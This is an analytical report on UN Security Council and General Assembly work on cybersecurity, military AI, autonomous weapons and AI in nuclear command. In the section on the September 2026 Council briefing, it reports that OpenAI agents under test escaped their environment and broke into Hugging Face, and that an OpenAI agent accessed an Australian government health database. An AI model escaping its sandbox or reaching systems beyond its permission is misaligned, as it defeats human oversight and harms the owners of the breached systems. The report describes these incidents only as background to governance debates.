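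Estonia convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on cybersecurity, an open debate, on 29 June 2021 (Security Council Report, *In Hindsight*, 2022). Speakers mostly restated what the General Assembly's groups had agreed. Estonia also consulted the other members on a draft presidential statement, which expressed concern about malicious uses of ICT, noted that existing international law applies and recognised the Assembly's work. Members broadly supported its aims, but Estonia dropped the draft after they disagreed over the wording on international law and some feared that a Council text would interfere with the Assembly's talks.

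This is a little surprising, because every UN member had accepted in the OEWG's report three months earlier that international law applies, and the draft apparently added little to that. Some members may have worried about how the Council would use the sentence later, since the Council, unlike a working group, can enforce the law.

The Republic of Korea's open debate on 20 June 2024 was more practical. Speakers discussed ransomware, attacks on health care and hacking to evade sanctions, and many talked about what the Council itself should do. On 8 November the United States convened a formal briefing on ransomware attacks against hospitals, with support from France, Japan, Malta, the Republic of Korea, Slovenia and the United Kingdom. China thought the subject too specialised and technical for the Council and preferred to discuss it elsewhere. Neither meeting led to a resolution or presidential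 statement on cybersecurity.

### Terrorism and sanctions

The Council has found it easier to act on cyber threats as part of another issue. In February 2017, under Ukraine's presidency, it adopted resolution 2341 on protecting critical infrastructure from terrorist attacks. As of March 2026, this was still the only Council resolution to mention "cybersecurity", which it lists among the measures needed to protect infrastructure. The Council called on states to reduce risks and prepare for attacks, and told its Counter-Terrorism Committee to look for good practices and gaps.

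Ukraine had good reason to care about infrastructure after the 2015 attack on its power grid. But the resolution concerns terrorists and does not address attacks by one state on another's grid. That limit probably helped it pass, since no permanent member had to accept a restriction on its own hackers. Technology can be contentious even in texts on terrorism. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes reportedly tense talks over new technology language in a presidential statement planned for the 25th anniversary of the 11 September attacks.

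North Korea is the closest the Council has come to dealing with a state's own hacking. The Council imposed sanctions over the country's nuclear and missile programmes, and a panel of experts monitored whether states complied. For years the panel also documented how North Korean hackers stole from banks and cryptocurrency companies, used ransomware and spied on bodies involved in enforcing the sanctions. It estimated the proceeds at hundreds of millions of dollars in some reporting periods and more than a billion in others. The panel concluded that hacking was a low-risk way to raise money and that the money helped pay for prohibited weapons.

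In May 2022 the United States put forward a draft resolution that would have turned some of these findings into measures. It would have:

- put sanctions on the Lazarus Group, which the draft described as part of North Korea's main intelligence agency;
- called on all states to stop North Koreans from hacking from their territory in order to evade sanctions, for example by sending the hackers home or closing their businesses;
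- called on North Korea to follow the Assembly's voluntary norms.

Thirteen members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it. According to Security Council Report, the cyber provisions had strong support during the negotiations, so they were probably not the main reason for the vetoes. The draft would have applied norm (c), on the misuse of a state's territory, to a specific case.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed at the end of April. It had been the closest thing the UN had to a regular investigator of North Korea's cyber operations. The sanctions remain in force.

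### Should the Council do more about cyber attacks?

At the June 2024 debate, the Republic of Korea spoke for the European Union and 63 states, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States. They argued that cyber attacks can worsen conflicts already before the Council and interfere with its sanctions and peacekeeping missions. Among supporters of a larger role for the Council, the Republic of Korea suggested that it request regular reports on cyber threats, and Slovenia suggested that it consider putting cybercriminals on sanctions lists. Germany wanted the Council to investigate cyber conflicts or help settle them. Article 34 of the Charter already lets the Council investigate any situation that might cause friction between states.

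Russia thinks the subject belongs in the Assembly's process. Its ambassador said in the debate that spreading discussion across several UN bodies could undo decades of results. He also argued that until states solve the problem of attribution, Council meetings might become "another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations".

The argument about attribution has some merit, because the Council has no technical staff to check who carried out an attack. It also suits a state that others often accuse of cyber attacks. But the Council often debates disputed facts about conventional attacks. In September 2025, for example, it met to discuss Poland's complaint that Russian drones had entered Polish airspace, which Russia called baseless.

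Egypt and Brazil made better objections, about who makes the rules and who has time to negotiate them. Egypt said the Council should not legislate on matters that need inclusive talks. 178 of the UN's members have no seat on the Council. Brazil had warned in 2023 that another forum would divert scarce resources and make consensus harder to reach, though it accepted that the Council might have to respond to specific incidents. The dispute therefore doesn't simply divide small states that want Council action from large ones that don't.

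Most supporters of a larger role for the Council reply that it can uphold the General Assembly's norms without writing its own. Switzerland said in the debate that developing rules was the Assembly's prerogative. Mozambique suggested that the Council should have a role in setting norms, but few other states did.

Russia has shown how the Council and the General Assembly could divide this work. In September 2024 the Council met after thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon, in what Lebanon described as an Israeli cyber attack. Russia, the state most opposed to regular Council meetings on cyber threats, recommended that Lebanon clarify what had happened by using the directory of contact points produced by the Assembly's OEWG. It also urged other states to answer promptly.

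Security Council Report offers small arms as a precedent, though it acknowledges that the two subjects are not directly analogous. The Council first debated small arms in 1999, and in 2001 a conference convened by the Assembly agreed on a programme to curb the illicit trade. The Council did not adopt a general resolution on small arms until 2013. In the meantime, it dealt with them in particular countries through arms embargoes, expert panels and peacekeeping mandates.

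The precedent is encouraging about whether the two bodies can work on the same subject, but less so about whether the Council can restrain powerful states. The Council imposed its embargoes on places such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. It might use similar measures against armed groups and isolated governments that engage in hacking, but it is very unlikely to use them against a state with a veto.

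### The first AI meetings

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Brazil, then an elected member, cautioned against treating AI too much as a security matter. In December, Albania and the United Arab Emirates held an Arria-formula meeting on AI and disinformation.

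The Council came closest to a text on AI in October 2024, when it adopted a presidential statement on scientific developments, drafted by Switzerland. Members promised to take scientific advances into account "more systematically" where these affect peace and security. All five permanent members accepted the statement, but only after negotiators had removed most of the practical steps. Early drafts had encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular conflicts and had mentioned expert advice for the Council. Negotiators also dropped a reference to anticipating the effects of new science, although this had been much of the statement's purpose.

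In December 2024 the United States convened a second formal briefing on AI. The speakers included Yann LeCun of Meta and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Slovenia welcomed hearing from industry and academia. Greece, France and the Republic of Korea held an Arria-formula meeting on AI in April 2025.

The Republic of Korea then organised the first open debate on AI, which began on 24 September 2025. The country's president, Lee Jae Myung, was due to chair it, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Russia questioned whether such a broad theme fell within the Council's mandate. China called for ethical norms and accountability, and wanted the Council to prioritise misuse by terrorists and criminals. France said that any Council role should complement work elsewhere in the UN.

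The Council produced no text on AI afterwards. According to the Stimson Center, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI on 31 December, shortly before leaving the Council, with the support of France, Denmark and Greece. Four members can issue such a statement at any time, and it does not commit the other eleven.

### The Council and advanced AI in 2026

On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. On 23 September France, which held the presidency, convened a ministerial briefing on the dangers of AI, chaired by its foreign minister. It was the first Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

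The meeting followed real incidents, unlike Russia's 1998 warning about information weapons. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They took about 17,600 actions over five days, according to the company's timeline, as cited in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

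The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council, along with Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bengio said the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solutions, and he rejected the idea that competition left them no choice. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more worried that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. But Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that all four wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

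The permanent members disagreed about how far international cooperation should go. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports statements from all five. The table lists their positions on AI and cyber threats side by side.

| | Cyber threats in the Council | AI in the Council |
|---|---|---|
| France | Backed a stronger role in 2024 | Convened the September 2026 briefing; wanted common rules within the UN and a global governance mechanism |
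| United Kingdom | Helped raise the attack on Georgia; backed a stronger role in 2024 | Convened the first meeting in 2023; in 2026 called for safety measures and openness from companies |
| United States | Helped raise the attack on Georgia; convened the 2024 ransomware briefing | Convened the December 2024 briefing; in 2026 opposed any drift towards global governance |
| China | Preferred more specialised forums | In 2026 called for international cooperation that balances development and security |
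| Russia | Wanted the Assembly to remain the main forum | In 2025 questioned the Council's mandate; in 2026 said each state should decide its own controls |

The change in the American position probably has more to do with politics in Washington than with any difference between cyber and AI. The United States convened its ransomware, spyware and AI meetings before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council in 2026 that dialogue must not become global governance and that fast progress was no reason to pause.

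France argued that AI falls within the Council's purview because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. It is still an open question whether AI could legally count as a threat to the peace under Article 39. The accounts of the September meeting contain no mention of the Council adopting anything.

The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in an open debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change. Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He pointed states to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel as ways to build cooperation; both are part of the wider UN process, not the Council.

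The permanent members do not agree enough to create a Council body for AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*. The center still thinks the debates matter, because states that keep endorsing ideas such as meaningful human control may gradually turn them into customary law. That could happen, but agreement so far is limited. Russia endorsed human control of AI in September but, in the same speech, left each government to decide what that control should be.

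## How did military AI reach the First Committee, and what has been agreed?

Until 2024 governments discussed military AI mostly outside the United Nations. The Netherlands held a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, and the Republic of Korea held a second in Seoul in September 2024. Officials met companies, academics and campaign groups at these summits, according to *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The Hague summit produced a Call to Action and the Seoul summit a Blueprint for Action, both non-binding. HCSS, a Dutch research centre, counts 58 endorsements for the Call to Action and 63 for the Blueprint. China endorsed the Call to Action but not the Blueprint.

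The United States announced its own project, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the time of the Hague summit. States that endorse the declaration accept voluntary guidelines for their own armed forces, such as testing their systems properly and having senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences.

The organisers could move quickly because only willing states had to agree, but roughly 130 UN members had not endorsed the Blueprint. Support did not keep growing, and only 35 of about 80 states signed the recommendations of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to the German technology site Heise (Ermert, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

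### From Seoul to New York

The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea took military AI to the First Committee five weeks after the Seoul summit. The draft resolution that the UN General Assembly circulated on 16 October 2024 had 22 sponsors, including Brazil, France, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. By the time of the vote, more than 60 states had joined as sponsors.

The sponsors gave broad participation as their main reason. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the Korean delegate said the two countries wanted to bring many states into the dialogue and that the First Committee had a role to play. The Dutch delegate wanted an approach that included as many positions as possible. A year later, the Dutch government made a plainer case for rules in *UNGA 1C80*, arguing that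 AI could protect civilians and prevent wars or do the opposite, depending on who used it.

The sponsors probably also wanted a wider audience for their own ideas. "Responsible" use had been the theme of both summits and of the American declaration, and they wrote it into the draft. If the Assembly adopted the text, a term that about 60 states had accepted would gain the standing of a UN resolution, which some states objected to.

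### What resolution 79/239 contains

The UN General Assembly adopted the sponsors' draft unchanged as resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). Its main legal statement is that international law, including the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The Assembly defined that life cycle as running from the stage before design through development, testing, sale and use to decommissioning.

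The breadth is useful because the laws of war mostly concern how armed forces fight, while engineers can introduce faults in an AI system years earlier, such as when they choose its training data. But the Assembly also wrote that the law applies "to matters governed by it", so this wording does not extend the law to new matters.

Suppose an army buys software that recommends targets from drone footage. Humanitarian law clearly governs an officer's decision to strike a recommended target, and it requires the officer to distinguish soldiers from civilians. It is much less clear which rule, if any, the company might be breaking if it trains the software on footage from a country with different buildings and clothing. The resolution prevents governments from claiming that a whole stage, such as training, is beyond the law, but it adds no duties at any stage.

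The rest of the resolution is mostly encouragement. The Assembly encouraged states to assess the effects of military AI, to address its opportunities and challenges at every level from national to global, and to hold exchanges with academics, companies and civil society. It encouraged the UN secretariat to hold exchanges too, but only if they were funded by voluntary contributions. It also called on states to voluntarily share knowledge with developing countries.

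Only two of the provisions required the UN to act. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others in a report, and put military AI on its provisional agenda for the following year as a sub-item under "General and complete disarmament".

The resolution does not define artificial intelligence or the military domain. It says responsible application includes AI that is human-centric, accountable, safe, secure, trustworthy and used lawfully. This list would be of little help to an official deciding whether to approve a particular system, because the resolution provides no test for any of these qualities.

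It also prohibits nothing, provides for no inspections and creates no body to negotiate rules. It mentions human judgment and control over the use of force only in the preamble, among the safeguards that states need. The Assembly asked for views mainly on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which have their own talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

The resolution does not cover civilian AI. This made the text easier to accept, but the boundary is hard to draw because armed forces can adapt commercial products. The Secretary-General later called the integration of civilian applications into the military domain a growing concern and urged states to look closely at the blurring line between civilian and military uses.

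The First Committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against. According to the UN General Assembly's record, the plenary adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Votes in favour fell by six, probably more because of attendance on Christmas Eve than because states changed their minds, since the number of opponents did not rise.

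### What states told the Secretary-General

The Secretary-General published his report, A/80/78, in June 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, published in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that it was his first on military AI. Thirty-one states and the European Union had replied by the April deadline, including China and Russia but not the United States. Egypt was the only African state to reply in time, and Microsoft was the only company. The report therefore gives a good picture of the disagreements among interested governments, but it is a poor guide to what most UN members think.

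The states that replied agreed on much about the technology. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) describes speed as both a chief advantage of AI, because armed forces can analyse information and make decisions faster, and a danger, because people have less time to think before they act. Several states feared that faster operations or technical failures could cause unintended escalation. Several also thought that AI could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more accurate.

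They disagreed about what to do.

| Question | Some states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Does military AI need new rules? | Yes: a binding framework, or norms that could become law later | No new legal measures for now; several opposed the idea of norms for "responsible" use |
| Should rules require human control? | Yes, at all times | Terms such as "meaningful human control" are too vague and could hamper legitimate research |
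| Should the same talks cover autonomous weapons? | Yes, as part of any discussion of military AI | The talks on autonomous weapons are separate and complementary |
| Where should states discuss it? | In a dedicated process, such as an Open-Ended Working Group | In existing UN bodies or the CCW group, with no new process for now |

States did not split into two blocs in their answers. Argentina, for example, warned against premature regulation that would limit legitimate defensive technologies, but also wanted a guarantee of significant human control.

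States also criticised the initiatives outside the UN. Some worried that so many separate efforts would fragment discussion of the subject, and some complained that the results did not reflect the views of all the states concerned. These criticisms supported the sponsors' case for using the UN, though they were partly about the sponsors' own summits.

The Secretary-General considered the Assembly's statement on international law an important baseline but thought important questions remained about how the law applies. He recommended that states take concrete steps that autumn towards a dedicated and inclusive process covering all of military AI.

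### Resolution 80/58 and the American reversal

The sponsors' 2025 draft asked for much less than that: three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. In the committee debate on 6 November, the Dutch delegate explained that some states were ready to move fast while others were still working out national policies, so the sponsors proposed to go step by step without presuming a fixed endpoint. The statement is in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record of the debate.

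The exchanges were to be open to all states, international organisations, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The office would write a factual summary for the First Committee, so participants would not have to negotiate a report and no state could block one. The secretariat estimated the extra cost at about $78,000, mostly for meeting services and documents.

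| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2: North Korea, Russia | 6: Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia, Syria |
| Plenary, 24 December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Committee, 6 November 2025 | 163 or 166 | 5: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 5 |
| Plenary, 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | 5: Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |

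For the 2025 committee vote, the automatic transcript gives 163 and *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives 166. The plenary figures are in *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025). The text became resolution 80/58.

The United States had sponsored the 2024 draft but voted against its successor. Its delegate told the committee that the Trump administration would reject any UN effort to assert control over AI. The delegate argued that the resolution risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces, and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

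Resolution 80/58 does not create such a regime, and its main addition to the earlier text was a three-day meeting. The American objection is more reasonable as a worry about where the process might lead, since the sponsors had not settled where it would end. The United States also rejected any reference to human rights law, although the 2024 draft that it sponsored contained one. The change of president explains the reversal better than any revision to the text.

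The American delegate did not reject rules for military AI in principle. The United States claimed to be the first country whose military had issued a policy on autonomy in weapons and adopted ethical principles for AI, and it welcomed talks outside the UN with other countries.

### Russia's objections

Russia mainly objected that the sponsors were promoting an exclusively Western approach. Its delegate argued that humanitarian law contains no criteria such as "human-centred" or "trustworthy" and that states had not agreed on them. Russia also criticised the favourable references to REAIM, which it considered a non-inclusive format.

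This point has some merit. The sponsors had taken the idea of responsible use from summits that most UN members had not endorsed. Mexico voted for the resolution but similarly complained that states had not yet had a chance to agree on what "responsible" means. It also saw an imbalance between countries that already use military AI and those that do not.

Russia's delegate also said that the text exaggerated the risks and that AI in weapons could make errors and miscalculation less likely. This is possible for some systems, but it depends on how well they work in real conditions. The resolution also already mentioned the potential benefits for protecting civilians.

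On procedure, Russia questioned the value of the Geneva exchanges. It said states could discuss military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission at no extra cost, and that the draft did not settle how participants would approve a final report. It feared a repeat of that May's consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. There, it said, a limited number of states had restated familiar positions. The cost argument is weak because the estimate was only $78,000. The Disarmament Commission also works by consensus, so Russia could have blocked any recommendations there.

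Belarus and Iran both abstained. Belarus wanted clear definitions and preferred to keep the subject in the Disarmament Commission and the CCW group. Iran thought it premature to claim that international law fully applies to AI and considered the term "responsible application" ambiguous and restrictive.

### China's position

China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in the 2024 committee vote or the 2025 plenary vote. It has put more effort into its own First Committee resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. In the 2024 debate its representative complained that export controls hit developing countries hardest and damaged supply chains. The committee approved China's text that day by 102 votes to 53, with 25 abstentions, a much narrower margin than for the text on military AI.

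China's interests help explain the difference. China would have to do little to follow the resolution on military AI, which, unlike export controls, does not restrict its access to technology. The Secretary-General's report also includes the view that states should not seek absolute military advantage through AI or use it to pursue hegemony. This resembles China's usual language, though the report does not attribute the view to any country.

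### Support with reservations

The committee held 14 separate votes on paragraphs of the 2025 draft and kept every paragraph. The one affirming that international law applies drew the most abstentions (12), with 144 votes in favour and one against.

The dispute was largely over human rights law. India voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph because it holds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and does not accept obligations under human rights law in that setting. Russia announced that it would abstain for a similar reason. States agree fairly widely that existing law covers military AI, but several major military powers dispute which parts apply.

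Other supporters wanted a stronger text. Egypt, which helped prepare the draft as part of a group of states, asked for clear language on human control and thought the resolution should not treat opportunities as equal to serious risks. Mexico was concerned about resistance to a clear reference to significant human control. A sponsor that gave Egypt and Mexico what they wanted would probably lose the support of some states that consider the term too vague. The large majorities depend partly on leaving such questions open.

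### Three days in Geneva

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The agenda in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) began with the resolution and the Secretary-General's report, to give everyone a shared starting point. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, for the Arms Control Association, that the United States did not attend.

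Participants still discussed American practice, including US forces' use of Maven to help identify targets during the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran earlier that year. They also heard about software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Many warned that such tools leave less time for informed human judgment and could multiply errors, making civilian deaths and unintended escalation more likely.

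Participants considered responses ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting, to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, to exchanges of information, but did not reach consensus. Russia firmly opposed any binding measures, although it has long wanted a cyber treaty. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful, and the Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months working out next steps for the Assembly.

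A modest result was predictable, because the Assembly had asked participants only to share perspectives. In GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury argue that the exchanges could lead to a more permanent forum that brings the scattered talks together. They expect this to be difficult, because many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to develop norms jointly. The absence of the United States supports their caution, since a forum without it could not test its ideas with one of the leading users of military AI.

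### The "structured dialogue"

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted the third Dutch and Korean resolution with 171 votes in favour, more than any earlier version received. The new text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website.

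The phrase suggests something more organised than the exchanges in June, but it still describes a dialogue rather than a negotiation. The sponsors also kept the word "responsible", despite earlier objections from Russia, Iran and Mexico. The rise in support does not show that the opponents have changed their minds, because 171 states could have voted in favour even if all ten states that opposed the 2025 resolution or abstained in the plenary had done the same again.

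The Dutch and Korean resolution deals with military AI in general, and a separate 2025 UN resolution deals with AI in nuclear command systems. The South Korean government overlooks the second when it calls the first the UN's only resolution on military AI.

A text with such a large majority in committee would normally pass in the plenary. The plenary was already acting on the committee's other texts by 4 December, when the Chinese broadcaster CGTN reported that the plenary had again adopted China's resolution on peaceful uses.

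### UNIDIR's centre and forum

In the summer of 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, the UN's first permanent platform on those issues. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had helped fund it, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story.

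The American and Russian governments funded the research centre even though both had voted against resolution 80/58. A research centre is easier for them to support because it cannot adopt rules or hold votes on their conduct. Officials from rival states can still compare evidence there, which may be useful while they disagree about what the Assembly should do.

As part of the centre, UNIDIR planned to launch a forum on military AI on 22 October, eight days before the committee vote. The forum was to bring together governments, companies, researchers and others from around the world, but Geiss was vague about what it would do.

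The centre has more specific plans for industry. UNIDIR is writing voluntary guidelines on responsible conduct for companies and arranged consultations that week with defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors. Geiss argued that companies' design and development choices determine whether military AI is reliable and can operate within the law. Another project concerns armed groups, which he said were already using AI to plan and carry out operations and organise supplies.

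## Why are autonomous weapons and nuclear command negotiated separately?

Autonomous weapons and nuclear command are negotiated separately more because of timing and sponsorship than because of any plan. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for about ten years when military AI in general reached the First Committee, and the Dutch and Korean sponsors left autonomous weapons to those talks. In 2025 a different group of states introduced a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. The UN therefore has three sets of talks on military AI.

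### The expert group in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. States concluded it in 1980 as a general treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and booby-traps. By 2005 it had five protocols (UN News, *Experts wrap up Geneva session on inhumane weapons treaty*, 2005). States that want rules on autonomous weapons could add another protocol instead of starting a new treaty.

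The convention's 128 parties work by consensus, and so does the Group of Governmental Experts they set up on autonomous weapons. Unlike the cyber groups of the same name, it is open to every party. Its mandate from 2023, which the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025) restated, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore draft the contents of an agreement while their governments still disagreed about whether it should be a treaty.

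The experts worked from a draft that the chair kept revising. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A drone that flies to an area and attacks whatever its software classifies as a tank would fit this description. The experts agreed on the wording only provisionally, because no part of the text would be final until all of it was.

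In September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in Citizen Digital, called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Campaigners accused leading countries of stalling. Still, the parties, including Russia and the United States, had agreed on what they were discussing, which states have yet to do for "responsible" military AI.

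### Austria's resolutions in New York

At least 65 UN members do not belong to the CCW. They have a say in the General Assembly, where Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The 2024 text, resolution 79/62, set up informal consultations in New York the following May. Ninety-six states attended, and the Geneva group briefed them on its work. The Netherlands said in its statement that autonomous weapons had gone from a future concern to a present one.

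The 2025 resolution was more cautious. Austria and its 30 co-sponsors encouraged further exchanges but did not ask for another meeting. Its main request, printed in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), was that the CCW's parties finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots was disappointed, as it wrote in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), because it believed most states wanted to start negotiating at once. In September, 42 states had told the Geneva group that they were ready to start. But the group still had a year of its mandate left, and the sponsors were trying to support it without prejudging the result.

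The First Committee adopted the text on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the plenary adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations lists Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against, and China among those abstaining.

The votes on single paragraphs, recorded by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), are more informative. In the plenary, no state voted against the paragraph affirming that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. The paragraph noting the Secretary-General's call for a binding treaty passed by 140 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. Because it only notes the call, this vote is still an imperfect measure of support for a treaty. The next resolution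 received 163 votes in favour in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and had to decide what would follow the expert group's mandate. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency interviewed in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), said Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and delegates worked informally all week.

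A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported negotiating it within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text; "consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate" |
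| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

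The conference decided that states would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028. It left open what the instrument would contain and whether it would be binding. The parties could still turn it into a protocol, but that would also require consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it.

Russia was responsible for the last round of cuts. Løvold reports that it objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Rauf also attributes the loss of the second phrase to Russia. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The American role is less clear. Løvold describes the United States and Russia as weakening the text together, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from both, but neither account identifies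 a phrase that was removed because of the United States.

The majority gained a little. The 2023 mandate already used the phrase "consider and formulate", so that alternative would have left the experts roughly where they were. Elaborating an instrument goes further than formulating elements of one, but only slightly after 13 years of discussion, and the result may be no more than a political declaration.

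Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. They have a model in the Oslo Process, in which willing states negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW. Rauf expects the choice to depend on the results of the next two years and on whether the majority is willing to act. A treaty among willing states can be stricter, but its members can leave. In 2025, for instance, several countries reportedly intended to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

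### A nuclear resolution without the nuclear powers

Nuclear command, control and communications systems warn leaders of an attack, help them decide what to do and transmit their orders. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are considering AI for their nuclear operations, including functions that could affect decisions, according to the European Leadership Network (2025).

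The dangers are partly technical. Developers have little data from real nuclear crises to train or test a model on, so a model that performs well in simulations might still mistake something harmless for an attack. An adversary could also corrupt the training data, possibly without anyone noticing until a crisis. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that officers under pressure may rely too much on a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

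In October 2025, six states without nuclear weapons (Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico) submitted a draft on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. The UN General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, which is unusually strong language for a body that can only recommend. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that independently start a decision to use nuclear weapons.

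The plenary adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

RSIS summarises states' objections to the resolution on AI in nuclear command. Russia thought the Assembly should not take up the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the resolution was too narrow, because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems, and complained that it did not account for differences in how states manage these systems and what they disclose.

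The complaint about benefits is accurate. The resolution mentions only opportunities for disarmament, such as better verification, and omits other possible benefits of AI, such as helping an early-warning centre recognise a false alarm. Russia's argument is harder to accept, because a mistaken launch would harm many states that have no part in talks among the nuclear powers.

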